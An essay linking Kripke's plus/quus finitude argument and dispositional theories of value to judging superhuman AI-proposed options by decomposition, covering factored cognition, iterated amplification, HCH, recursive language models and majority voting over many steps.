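# Judging options beyond human comprehension by breaking them into parts

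## The finitude problem and the search for a verdict without a better judge

Judging by decomposition is a way to evaluate an option that is too large or strange for anyone to take in. Someone splits the option into parts, a person judges the parts, and a rule turns those judgments into a verdict on the whole. The idea has drawn interest in AI safety, where researchers worry that AI systems may propose plans no human could read through, let alone check. The underlying difficulty is older, and philosophers first met it when asking what the plus sign means.

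The American philosopher Saul Kripke set out the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke presented the book's sceptical argument as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and did not endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. But he does seem to have been speaking for himself in the part that matters most for judging large options, an objection to one particular theory of meaning. Guardo (2021) reads the book this way in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*.

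### Plus and quus

Take a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (For anyone there is some number they have never reached. Kripke picked a small one for convenience.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. A sceptic objects that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should say 5, because what she meant by "+" all along was a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

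x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. Nobody believes the sceptic, and Kripke calls the suggestion wild, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The puzzle is to find that fact. It isn't a puzzle about arithmetic, since 68 and 57 make 125 whatever she means by her symbols, or about memory, since the sceptic lets her recall her whole past perfectly. Pointing to a rule she learned doesn't help much either. She might say that she learned to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic will answer that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

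A more promising answer appeals to dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if a certain situation arises, whether or not it ever does. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Similarly, the woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her about 68 and 57, and a person who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. On the dispositional theory, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked.

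Guardo illustrates the theory's obvious appeal with an invented word, "karatakai", for the colour of a certain ripe fruit. When speakers come across a shade they have never seen, they can't tell from their past use of the word whether it covers the new shade. Yet they already have some tendency to call the shade karatakai or to refuse, and it is natural to think that this tendency determines whether the word applies.

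Kripke replies that our dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too large for a human mind to grasp. *A CRITIQUE OF KRIPKE’S FINITUDE ARGUMENT* quotes his remark that a person asked to add them might shrug, or even "die of old age before the questioner completes his question". Reading out two numbers of five billion digits each, at one digit a second without breaks, would take about 317 years, so no one has a disposition to answer with their sum.

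So the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the woman to have any disposition to add them, and to give 5 for all other pairs. Both functions then fit everything she has done and everything she would do. If only her dispositions can determine what she means, nothing makes it true that she means plus. This is the finitude problem. Guardo notes that the name is slightly misleading, because the objection would still hold if a person had infinitely many dispositions involving "+", since those dispositions would cover only a finite part of addition.

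Kripke made two further objections to the theory. The first is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The second is that a disposition describes what someone will say, while a meaning is supposed to determine what they ought to say. Both objections apply to small sums as much as to large ones, so a judge who sticks to small questions still faces them.

### The idealized judge

The obvious repair is to ask what the woman would say if she had more memory and time. We can call this improved version of a person the idealized judge. She can hear all of the five-billion-digit question, and her answer settles what the actual woman means.

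One of Kripke's two objections is that nobody knows what the idealized judge would say. *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko, 2008) quotes the passage in which Kripke wonders what would happen "if my brain were stuffed with extra brain matter", or if a magic elixir prolonged his life, and recommends leaving such questions to science fiction writers. A person with such a brain might add, but she might also go mad or start answering 5.

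The defender of the theory can rule those outcomes out by stipulating that the enlarged person carries out the intentions she already has about large numbers. She will then certainly give the sum if she intended addition, but whether she intended addition is the question in dispute. Kripke's second objection is that the appeal to a better judge is circular here, because we can pick the right improvement only by assuming what the person meant.

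Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, make the circularity easier to see. There are many ways to give a person unlimited memory. One version of her might have a carbon-based brain and another a silicon-based one, and for all anyone knows, the carbon version would add while the silicon version would quadd (compute quus). We would choose the carbon version to show what the actual woman means, but only because we already think she means addition.

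The disposition to answer the largest sums may also not be the woman's own. The philosopher Paul Boghossian supposes that these sums would take a brain the size of the universe, and what such a brain would answer is a fact about that brain. With it, she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she has it in her to win the world championship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses this comparison to argue that she has no disposition to answer the huge sums.

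Many philosophers think this is too strict, because science idealizes constantly. Jerry Fodor, whose version of this reply Kowalenko defends, cites frictionless planes and perfectly elastic molecules. Perfectly elastic collisions would require a world without electrical forces, and physicists accept the gas laws even though no one has much idea what such a world would be like. Martin Kusch objected that the cases differ, since real gases come close to the ideal gas law and physicists can add the neglected forces back in to get better predictions, while nothing comparable is possible for unlimited memory. Kowalenko answers that idealization is used to isolate a single process from whatever interferes with it, as well as to approximate, and an ability to add, considered apart from limited memory, looks like such a process. Podlaskowski and Jones would leave memory out of the model of the person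 altogether instead of imagining a larger memory, because they think there are many ways to enlarge a trait and only one way to ignore it.

These replies are quite plausible for addition. Running out of memory halfway through a sum seems to get in the way of adding, rather than being part of what the person means by "+". It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for values.

### From meaning to values

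The sceptic's argument about words also bears on desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 cigar. Smoking that cigar satisfies the desire and smoking a Café Crème doesn't, much as one continuation of a number series fits a rule and another doesn't. If no fact settles which rule a person follows, then arguably no fact settles what would satisfy their desires either.

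Some philosophers have also proposed for values the kind of theory that Kripke attacked for meaning. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay from 1989, Lewis (2009) defines values as exactly those things that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He says this definition raises the question, among others, of which conditions count as ideal. For everyday options, it may be enough for the person to be calm and well informed and to have imagined the option vividly. The difficulty arises with superhuman options, which even a calm and well-informed human could not take in.

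It is easy to build a quus for values. We can start with a person's ranking of all the options they could understand, and extend it to superhuman options in two ways. The first extension continues as we would expect, so if the person hates cruelty in a village, a world with the same cruelty in every village ranks low. The second ranks every option beyond the person's understanding as worthless, whatever it contains. Both extensions match every judgment that the person has made or would make. If only those judgments fix the person's values, it is hard to see what makes the first extension theirs rather than the second.

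In one respect the problem is harder for values than for addition. The two five-billion-digit numbers have a sum whether or not anyone can find it, and the sceptic only asks what connects the woman's "+" to it. On a dispositional theory of value, nothing corresponds to the sum, so if a person has no disposition toward an option, there may be no verdict to find. Someone could consistently accept this and say that human values don't extend to superhuman options, but that doesn't help a person who has to accept or refuse one. Someone who thinks that things are good or bad regardless of what anyone would judge will reject the dispositional theory. For them, the finitude problem is only the practical one of how to find out whether an option is good when nobody can survey it.

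The appeal to an idealized judge also looks weaker here. We could distinguish the ability to add from the limits on it, but a person's limits may be part of how he values things. Suppose a man cares more about a few friends than about any number of strangers, partly because he can keep only a few people in mind. If his mind were enlarged until he could keep ten million people in mind, the preference may well disappear. We can't tell whether the enlargement removed an obstacle to his values or replaced them unless we already know what his values were, which is the same circularity Kripke identified.

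### An option of 50 million pages

Suppose an AI proposes a society of ten million minds of a new kind, and a person has to decide whether it should come into being. The full description is 50 million pages long, or five pages for each mind. At 300 pages a day, reading it would take about 456 years. Someone who read at that rate from age twenty to eighty would finish about 13 percent and forget most of it.

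A summary can't replace the original. A fifty-page summary has one page for every million in the original, and whoever writes it decides what to include. A person who approves of the summary has approved only of a much shorter description, one that would fit many different societies.

Length is only part of the difficulty. A person might understand many of the pages individually, such as those on how the minds settle disputes, whether they can leave, and what happens to the ones who break the rules, much as anyone who can add can handle any single column of an enormous sum. But these are minds of a new kind, and some pages might describe states that resemble nothing in human life. Such a page might say that the minds spend most of their existence in a condition that no human has ever been in and no human concept captures. A person could read that page in a minute, but spending another 456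 years on it would not make it any clearer.

A person may be unable to judge an option because it is too long or because it requires concepts that no human has. The proposed society presents both problems. Addition models the length problem well but not the concept problem, because a huge sum uses the same ten digits as a small one.

The decomposition reply divides the option into parts and keeps the judge as they are, with an ordinary brain and lifespan. The judge answers questions of a size that people already answer, and the verdict on the society follows from those answers. Simon Blackburn, Neil Tennant and Jared Warren have defended replies of this general kind for addition, where the small questions are single steps of the calculation. If the approach carries over to values, Kripke's complaints about the idealized judge no longer apply, at least in their original form, because nobody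 has to guess what a person with a larger brain and a longer life would say, or choose among several such people.

This works only if a person can judge each part. That can fail even in logic. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, points out that a single step of a proof may involve a sentence too long for anyone to read, and that the step does not break down into smaller ones. The page about the unfamiliar condition raises a similar worry, though the obstacle there is a missing concept rather than length.

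The answers also have to combine. With a sum, this means taking the columns in the right order and carrying correctly, and Podlaskowski doubts that a person who can manage each column can therefore keep a trillion of them in order. With a society, the value of the whole may also not depend on the parts in such a regular way, in which case a person could approve of every page and still have reason to reject the whole.

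The result also has to count as the person's own verdict. A procedure can take someone's answers and produce a conclusion that they do not hold and never would. Choosing how to split the option and combine the answers could bring back Kripke's circle if choosing well requires knowing the person's verdict in advance. Addition allows a partial check, since anyone can compare the assembled answer with the right one on sums of moderate length. For the society of ten million minds, no one has a verdict to compare it with, so a bad way of combining the answers could look exactly like a good one.

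## How small steps answer the problem for addition

Adding two five-billion-digit numbers by hand takes longer than any human lifetime, but each step is no harder than what children learn at school. A much shorter sum has the same kinds of steps. Suppose the woman who has never added a number as large as 57 has to add 4,867 and 915 on paper.

She lines the numbers up on the right, so that the 5 is under the 7, and starts with the rightmost column. She adds the two digits, writes the last digit of the total underneath, and carries a 1 if the total is 10 or more. Then she moves one column to the left and does the same, adding any carried 1. Where one number has run out of digits, she treats the gap as a 0. She stops when neither number has any digits left and she has nothing to carry.

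| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry in | Total | She writes | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 and 9 | 0 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 and a gap | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The answer is 5,782. In general, if a column has the digits a and b and a carry c, she writes the last digit of a + b + c and carries 1 if the sum is at least 10. The sum is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. With ten possible upper digits, ten possible lower digits and two possible carries, there are only 200 different columns.

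Someone could test her on all 200 possible columns in under an hour. The five-billion-digit sum would take her about 158 years at one column a second, but every column would be one from the test.

### Dispositions for single steps

Kripke assumed that a dispositional theory needs the woman to have a disposition to answer every sum. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, replied that a disposition can cover cases in which no one could display it. A brittle glass would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri. Even if the glass would decay long before it got there, that hardly seems to make it less brittle. Blackburn thinks the woman's inability to repeat her procedure billions of times is like the glass's inability to make the journey.

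So he defines what she means by "+" through what he calls her extended dispositions. An answer accords with them if it meets either of two conditions:

- she is disposed to give the answer and to keep it after investigation, or
- she would accept the answer if she repeated, some number of times, procedures she is disposed to use, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often.

The second condition deals with huge sums. The first deals with mistakes, since people who add are also disposed to withdraw an answer and replace it with another.

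Neil Tennant proposed a slightly different answer in 1997, building on a suggestion by Jon Cogburn. In the passage that Podlaskowski quotes, Tennant calls it "too extravagant a demand" that a person be able to carry out every command to add. He would instead show her any stretch of a calculation and ask whether any part small enough to take in is correct. Podlaskowski illustrates this with a fragment from the middle of a sum, where 6 7 is written above 1 5, with a carried 1 over the 6 and 8 2 underneath. The woman can confirm that the fragment is right without knowing whether it comes from the third and fourth columns or the billionth. Tennant calls her dispositions to handle such fragments factorizable.

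Tennant's person checks a sum rather than calculating it, as Blackburn's does. This difference matters for long sums because a checker can start at any column. If a machine wrote out all five billion columns, the woman could check any of them today.

The most detailed version, which Guardo sets out, is Jared Warren's from 2020. Warren separates three kinds of disposition. The woman has a simple disposition to say 5 when someone asks for 2 + 3. She has a complex disposition to answer 3,997 when someone asks for 1,091 + 2,906, because she gets the answer by working through the columns. For a sum too long to finish in her lifetime, she has neither, but she still has a composite disposition. A person has a composite disposition to give an answer if certain dispositions they have, linked together, would produce that answer.

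Guardo's example is a very slow adder who is working out 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825 and will die before he reaches the fourteenth column. That column contains a 1 and a 3, with nothing to carry in. While he is alive, the adder is already disposed to write 4 under those digits, and his death will only prevent him from doing so in this column. Likewise, he is disposed to write 9 in the fifteenth column, under a 7 and a 2. If we put the outputs for all fifteen columns in order, we get the correct sum, 945,366,953,405,264, even though the adder never gives that answer.

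This seems to exclude even the version of quus that departs from addition only for numbers too large for the woman. To compute that function in columns, she would first have to measure the numbers and, if they were too long, ignore the digits and write 5. She has no disposition to do that. And since the table has only 200 entries, the sceptic can't hide a strange entry where she will never reach it.

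The sceptic can still suggest that her small dispositions depend on the column's position. Perhaps she is disposed to say that 3 and 5 make 8 only when they are not part of an enormous calculation. Blackburn compares this to supposing that a glass is "shmittle" rather than brittle, meaning that it breaks when struck except in some cases nobody has observed. He thinks anyone who takes this seriously is doubting dispositions in general, whereas Kripke's point was meant to hold even if people have dispositions. Blackburn also doubts that a person could follow a bent rule without being different in other ways. A bricklayer who takes "add two bricks at a time" to mean two at a time up to a thousand, then four at a time, may react differently to the foreman's order from the start, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks.

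This is a good answer to the sceptic, but adding isn't quite like being brittle, because doing sums for a century would certainly change a person, whereas being on Alpha Centauri doesn't change the glass.

### Keeping the columns in order

Besides filling in each column, the woman has to start on the right, move one column to the left each time, and recognize the end. Podlaskowski calls the tendencies to do this combinatory dispositions, and he doubts that people have them for very long sums. He thinks we shouldn't assume that moving on from the trillionth column takes the same disposition as moving on from the tenth. He asks us to imagine someone whose attention wanders and who has almost no working memory. This person may be able to add the digits in any column of a ten-column sum, but nothing ensures that he will take the columns in the right order. Podlaskowski argues that a sum with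 enough columns would put any of us in this person's position, which is known as the combination problem.

The argument is convincing for someone who adds in her head. It is weaker for someone who adds on paper, because the written digits show which column comes next. It is always the one just to the left of the last digit written, and a small mark above it shows the carry. She doesn't have to remember how many columns she has done, and if she stopped halfway, someone else could continue from the marks on the page. So the disposition to move from one column to the next can be about as small as the disposition to fill in a column.

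Mistakes are harder to deal with. If she makes one slip in every thousand columns on average, she has about a 37 percent chance of getting a thousand columns right in a row. Even at one slip in a million, the five-billion-digit sum would contain about 5,000 errors. So if she actually repeated her procedure often enough to finish, she would not write the correct sum. The defender has to take what she reliably writes under each pair of digits and link those answers together. That gives the right result, but it is no longer a prediction of anything she would do, even with unlimited time.

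Blackburn's first condition counts answers that a person keeps after investigation. In a passage that Podlaskowski quotes, Martin Kusch raised the related objection that repeating a calculation need not move anyone towards the right result. Each check might even make the result less reliable. Someone who goes over a long sum late at night could easily talk herself out of a correct answer. Repetition helps if each check is usually right and doesn't depend on the earlier ones, because the correct answer will then come up most often, but a tired person rereading her own work doesn't meet these requirements.

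Warren calls a judgment stable if the share of other answers approaches zero as the number of independent attempts grows. Berg (2025) objects in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that someone who computed quus on every prime-numbered attempt would also pass this test, since primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

Kusch also rejected Tennant's version outright, arguing that dispositions to add modest numbers can't show that a person has dispositions to add enormous ones. Podlaskowski points out that Tennant never claimed they could, because Tennant denied that the person needs dispositions to add enormous numbers at all. But Podlaskowski thinks the objection has some force if it is read as a worry about tasks whose smallest steps are themselves enormous.

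### Steps that stay large

Steps in a proof vary in size, unlike columns in a sum, which are the same size however long the sum is. Podlaskowski's example is the word "and" in natural deduction, a style of proof in which each logical word has a rule for introducing it and a rule for removing it. The rule for introducing "and" lets us infer "p and q" from the sentences p and q. The rule for removing it lets us infer p, and also q, from "p and q".

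Suppose that p is a billion words long. Inferring "p and q" is still a single step, but that step includes p, and nobody could keep p in mind or perhaps live long enough to read it. Podlaskowski sees no way to break the step into parts small enough for a person to manage. If he is right, a person's dispositions to take small steps can't settle that she means "and" by "and", because those dispositions don't cover every use of the rule. He calls this the input problem.

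It may be less serious for "and" than he suggests.

The rule depends only on the form of the sentences, so a clerk could check the step one symbol at a time. He would compare the first symbol of the conclusion with the first symbol of p, then the second with the second, and so on through the "and" to the end of q. Each comparison is as small a step as adding one column of digits, and he could make all of them without understanding p. That may be enough for a rule of logic, since the inference is valid whatever p is about. It wouldn't be enough to judge whether p describes something good, because the clerk would finish without knowing what p describes. The input problem may therefore be more serious outside logic than in Podlaskowski's example.

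### Leaving a limit out

Podlaskowski thinks both of his problems have the same solution, which he adapts from his earlier work with Jones. It relies on the difference between idealization and abstraction, two ways of simplifying a model. In an idealization, we replace a real quantity with one the thing doesn't have, as when a physicist treats the bob of a pendulum as if it had no size. In an abstraction, we leave the quantity unspecified. A model of the pendulum may not mention its temperature, but that doesn't mean the pendulum has no temperature or a temperature of zero.

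On his view, there is only one way to leave out the size of the woman's memory, so the defender avoids the circular choice among larger memories. The abstract version has the same small dispositions as the real woman, both for filling in columns and for moving between them, and nothing in the model makes them fail after a certain number of steps. He answers the input problem by leaving out the length of a sentence in the same way.

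For any one trait this seems right, since a model either gives the trait a value or doesn't. But someone still has to decide which traits to leave out. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, show why this is difficult with a pocket calculator that has a processor, a ten-digit display and an equally limited memory. They question the natural view that the processor does the adding and the display and memory only restrict which sums it can do. The processor and memory together would point to a different function, so they ask why the processor alone should determine which function the calculator computes. They also note that a processor without memory may not add long numbers at all, because combining single columns into a whole sum probably requires storing something along the way.

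Podlaskowski could reply that he leaves out only the limit on memory and keeps the memory itself. But that seems to leave an unlimited memory, which is an idealization.

There is a better reply for addition on paper. The woman has to keep track of only one carry and one place on the page, whether she is at the second column or the five-billionth. Any memory that can do this leads to the same answer, so its exact size doesn't matter, much as a planet's temperature doesn't matter to its orbit. This supports Podlaskowski's conclusion, but the support depends on how column addition works. If a larger memory would change the answer, a model that leaves out memory size doesn't determine the answer. A larger memory could well change the answer for the man who cares most about a few friends partly because he can keep only a few people in mind.

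Podlaskowski thinks the choice of traits is a matter for science. He distinguishes competence, the ability itself, from performance, which also depends on factors such as attention and tiredness. He expects researchers can separate the two without first assuming what anyone means. He cites Kowalenko's survey of research on mental arithmetic, which suggests that the brain systems people use for adding can be isolated from those that limit memory. He admits that the separation would fail in a simple neural network, where the limits of memory depend on the same nodes and weights as the skill, but he thinks such a network leaves out too much to be a good model of the brain.

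Handfield and Bird also raise a difficulty for the view that the woman is disposed to finish the enormous sum and death merely stops her. C. B. Martin and John Heil had defended a view of this kind. In reply, Handfield and Bird compare two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant and avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his drink, which blocks the effect of his intolerance without removing it. Jim's body makes lactase, and nobody would say that he is also lactose intolerant but has a built-in remedy. A permanent obstacle inside a person seems to remove a disposition, whereas a temporary or external one only blocks it. Drunkenness may leave the woman's ability to add intact, but a body that will decay within 200 years isn't disposed to finish a 200-year sum.

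This objection is strong against Martin and Heil but much weaker against Warren, since nothing permanent in the woman stops her from writing 4 under a 1 and a 3. It does suggest that the term "composite disposition" is too strong. The woman has the small dispositions, and the answer to the whole sum follows from them, but she isn't disposed to give that answer in the way a glass is disposed to break.

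### What a value judgment would need

The reply works for addition partly because addition has a procedure, which most words lack. *A CRITIQUE OF KRIPKE’S FINITUDE ARGUMENT* quotes Boghossian's example of the word "horse", which applies even to horses too far away or too long ago for any speaker to have had contact with them. Working through columns, as in addition, can't settle whether the word applies to such a horse. Podlaskowski notes that nobody has shown that Blackburn's approach extends to every kind of word, though he sees no obvious obstacle.

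A value judgment could probably do without a finite table, since people can judge small situations they have never met before. But they need some disposition to answer each small question, and their answer must stay the same when the question is part of a larger option. Addition meets this second condition, because 1 and 3 make 4 in any column if nothing is carried in. Value judgments may not, because a rule that forbids anyone to leave might be acceptable on a ship but terrible in a society of ten million minds.

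Judging a society in parts would be much harder without a procedure for combining the answers. The woman learned to carry when she learned to add, so combining the columns is part of the same skill as adding each one. But nobody grows up learning how to turn judgments about 50 million pages into a judgment of a society. If an engineer or a philosopher supplies a method, the verdict depends on that person's choices as well as on the judge's answers.

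An addition problem also has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's dispositions. Mathematicians can define the sum of two whole numbers without mentioning columns or people. Adding 0 to x gives x, and adding the number after y to x gives the number after x + y. From this definition they can prove that the column method is right for numbers of any length, including numbers nobody will ever add. Blackburn claims only that dispositions can select which function a person means, and he agrees with Kripke that they don't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule.

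Whether a value judgment needs an independent answer depends on what the procedure is for. If things are good or bad regardless of what anyone would judge, we need a reason to think that the assembled verdict matches the truth. On a dispositional theory, the assembled verdict could settle what the person's values imply, but we would then have to explain why this way of combining the answers settles it and another doesn't. Mathematicians can use the definition of addition to prove that a method works for numbers of every size, but neither view provides a definition of "good" that would allow a similar proof for options.

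## Splitting an option into questions: factored cognition and amplification

There is no standard way to split a 50-million-page description of a society into questions, so someone has to work out the questions along the way. AI researchers have studied how people might do this under the name factored cognition, which means splitting a hard thinking task into many small, mostly independent tasks. The person doing each task knows little or nothing about the others.

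*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a nonprofit that ran much of the early research, starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. She could answer harder questions if, during those 15 minutes, she could also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy would have 15 minutes too, but would run so fast that she would get its answer immediately. If every copy could call on another 100 copies, and so on, a huge amount of work could go into one question even though nobody would spend more than 15 minutes on it.

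In a 2018 talk, Ought described how this could work with real people:

1. A question arrives in a person's workspace, along with a budget that limits how much further work it can set off.
2. The person answers it, or makes notes and asks subquestions, dividing the budget among them.
3. Each subquestion goes to someone else, who sees only that subquestion and deals with it in the same way.
4. The replies come back, and the first person uses them to answer the original question.

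The questions form a decomposition tree, with the original question at the top and leaf questions, which people answer directly, at the bottom. Since nobody works for long or sees the other workspaces, all the thinking that carries over from one step to the next is written down. To ask about something large, people pass a pointer, a link that the next person can open a little at a time. For example, someone can ask why the main character of a novel crashed the car without pasting the novel into the question.

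Ought pointed out that a tree like this can run any computer program, because people can carry out the program's instructions one by one. So if a tree fails on some problem, it is because people working for a few minutes at a time couldn't come up with the right procedure, not because the tree couldn't run it.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

If every person in the tree has 100 helpers, the fifth level below the top has ten billion people. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that never builds the whole tree.

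Iterated amplification starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X, that answers at random. H receives a question, asks X some subquestions, and uses any helpful replies to answer it. At first none of the replies help, so X can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can use X to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns to answer these without asking subquestions. Letting H consult X is the amplification step, and training X to match these assisted answers is often called distillation. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree of subquestions that X imitates.

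This would still take a lot of H's time, so a second model, H′, learns to stand in for H. Four processes run side by side:

- H answers some questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
- H′ learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
- H′ answers many more questions with help from X.
- X learns to predict the answers that H′ and X reached together.

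What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies, because nobody gives X a score or a list of correct answers. This makes the method look suitable for value judgments. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, and X could split these questions further, by route or by group of passengers. To combine the answers, H has to decide how much cost a given benefit is worth and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgments from H too, which requires H to have a reasonably settled way of making them.

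OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes two assumptions behind the method. A person who can't do a whole task must still be able to identify the smaller parts of any piece of it, and must be able to do the smallest pieces. To defend a computer network, for instance, someone could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces would be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

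The 2018 experiments tested neither assumption. They used a short hand-written program in place of H, on five toy tasks with at most 64 items each.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Find where it is after half the rounds, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a chain of definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
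| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled item, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

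X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification took thousands of calls to the program that split the questions. This showed that the loop can work when good splits are available, but Christiano and colleagues were clear that it didn't show whether people can find good splits for real problems.

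If training worked perfectly and never stopped, X would answer every question exactly as H would after consulting X. Christiano had already described this limit in 2016 and named it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. No one in HCH is smarter or lives longer than the original person, so HCH seems to avoid Kripke's complaints about better judges, although one could argue that HCH as a whole is such a judge.

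Training X discards the tree of questions, however, and Christiano and colleagues expected that X might learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. This makes X practical to run, but nobody can then trace its judgment of a society back to particular pages.

### What researchers have built since

Language models now do the splitting themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model and let the model write code that cuts the text up and calls a model on the pieces. One of their tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, and 76.0 with up to three levels of calls. More than half of the improvement therefore came from writing code rather than from calling other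 models.

A single level of calls was enough to get 91 percent correct answers on texts of 6 to 11 million tokens, which are far too long for GPT-5 to take in. At about 500 tokens a page, the description of the society would be more than 2,000 times as long as the longest of these texts.

More levels don't always help. On questions about large collections of computer code, Zhang and colleagues got the same score with three levels as with none. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated their core experiments with two other models, reports redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays.

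In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to decide when to pass work to copies of itself. It learned to use trees of copies up to ten levels deep. Each copy earns a reward for solving its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus based on the share of its subtasks that other copies solve. With a bonus weight of 0.4, a copy that solves its task and has half of its subtasks solved earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2.

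Gandhi and colleagues' result is impressive, but their method needs an outside measure of success, either an exact check or another AI model's opinion. The 2018 proposal by Christiano and colleagues had no such measure and relied on H's way of combining answers. For values, this is the most important difference between the two. An exact check works for a crafting game, where a copy either has made the item or hasn't. Nobody has such a check for whether a society of ten million minds is good, and if an AI judge scores the answers, the model will learn the judge's standards instead of the person's.

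### The proposed society as a tree

The description of the society has five pages on each mind. If each leaf question covers ten pages, or two minds, there are 5 million leaf questions. If people higher up split their questions into ten, the seven levels above the leaves have 500,000, 50,000, 5,000, 500, 50, 5 and 1 questions, which brings the total to 5,555,556.

At 15 minutes each, answering them would take one person about 158 years of non-stop work. If everyone on a level works at the same time, each of the eight levels takes 15 minutes and the verdict is ready in two hours, but this requires 5 million readers for the leaves. A thousand people working normal hours would need about eight months, which a government could easily afford.

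The leaves account for about 143 of the 158 years, so organizing the work in a tree takes only 11 percent more time than having people read every page once. The added time is small because each person in the tree has so little to do. Each reader learns about two minds, and the person at the top gets five answers, each summing up two million lives.

Finding out how the minds affect one another would take more questions. There are about 12.5 trillion pairs of ten-page parts, and comparing them all at 15 minutes a pair would take about 357 million years of labour. Even that would miss anything that depends on three or more parts together. So in practice a person has to choose which comparisons to make.

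### Wrong leaves and voting

If readers get one leaf question in a thousand wrong, 5,000 of the 5 million answers are wrong. Someone who relies on ten leaves then has a 1 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The chance is about 10 percent one level up, where there are a hundred leaves below, and 63 percent with a thousand leaves. Similarly, in the toy tasks of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each further level because a correct answer depended on several correct answers below it.

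The harm from wrong answers depends on how the people higher up use them. If they want to know how well the minds live on average, 5,000 scattered mistakes hardly matter. But if one report of slavery is enough to reject the society, a few thousand false reports will make them reject any proposal, however good.

The obvious remedy is to ask several readers each question and take the majority answer. If the questions are yes-or-no and the readers make mistakes independently, three readers per leaf would leave about 15 wrong leaves instead of 5,000. Five would give about a 95 percent chance that every leaf is right. The total labour rises to about 730 years, but with enough readers the work still takes two hours.

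Voting makes things worse when most people get a question wrong. If 60 percent of readers misunderstand a page, a majority of five will be wrong 68 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time. Voting also helps little when readers make the same mistake for the same reason. Perfect copies of one person, given the same page in the same state of mind, would all make the same mistake, so asking five would be no better than asking one.

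Using different people avoids that but creates another difficulty for value judgments. If three readers find a custom acceptable and two find it cruel, perhaps nobody has made a mistake, and the vote only shows which values are more common among the readers. Voting also can't make up for a missing question. If nobody higher up asks whether the minds can leave, extra readers only make the answers to other questions more reliable.

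### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can work very well when the splits are good. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

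Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. If a single sample is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, then the right answer wins with probability

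pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run. The effect of k is dramatic. Here is what the formula gives for an error rate of one in a thousand per sample:

| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 | 35 percent |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9 percent |

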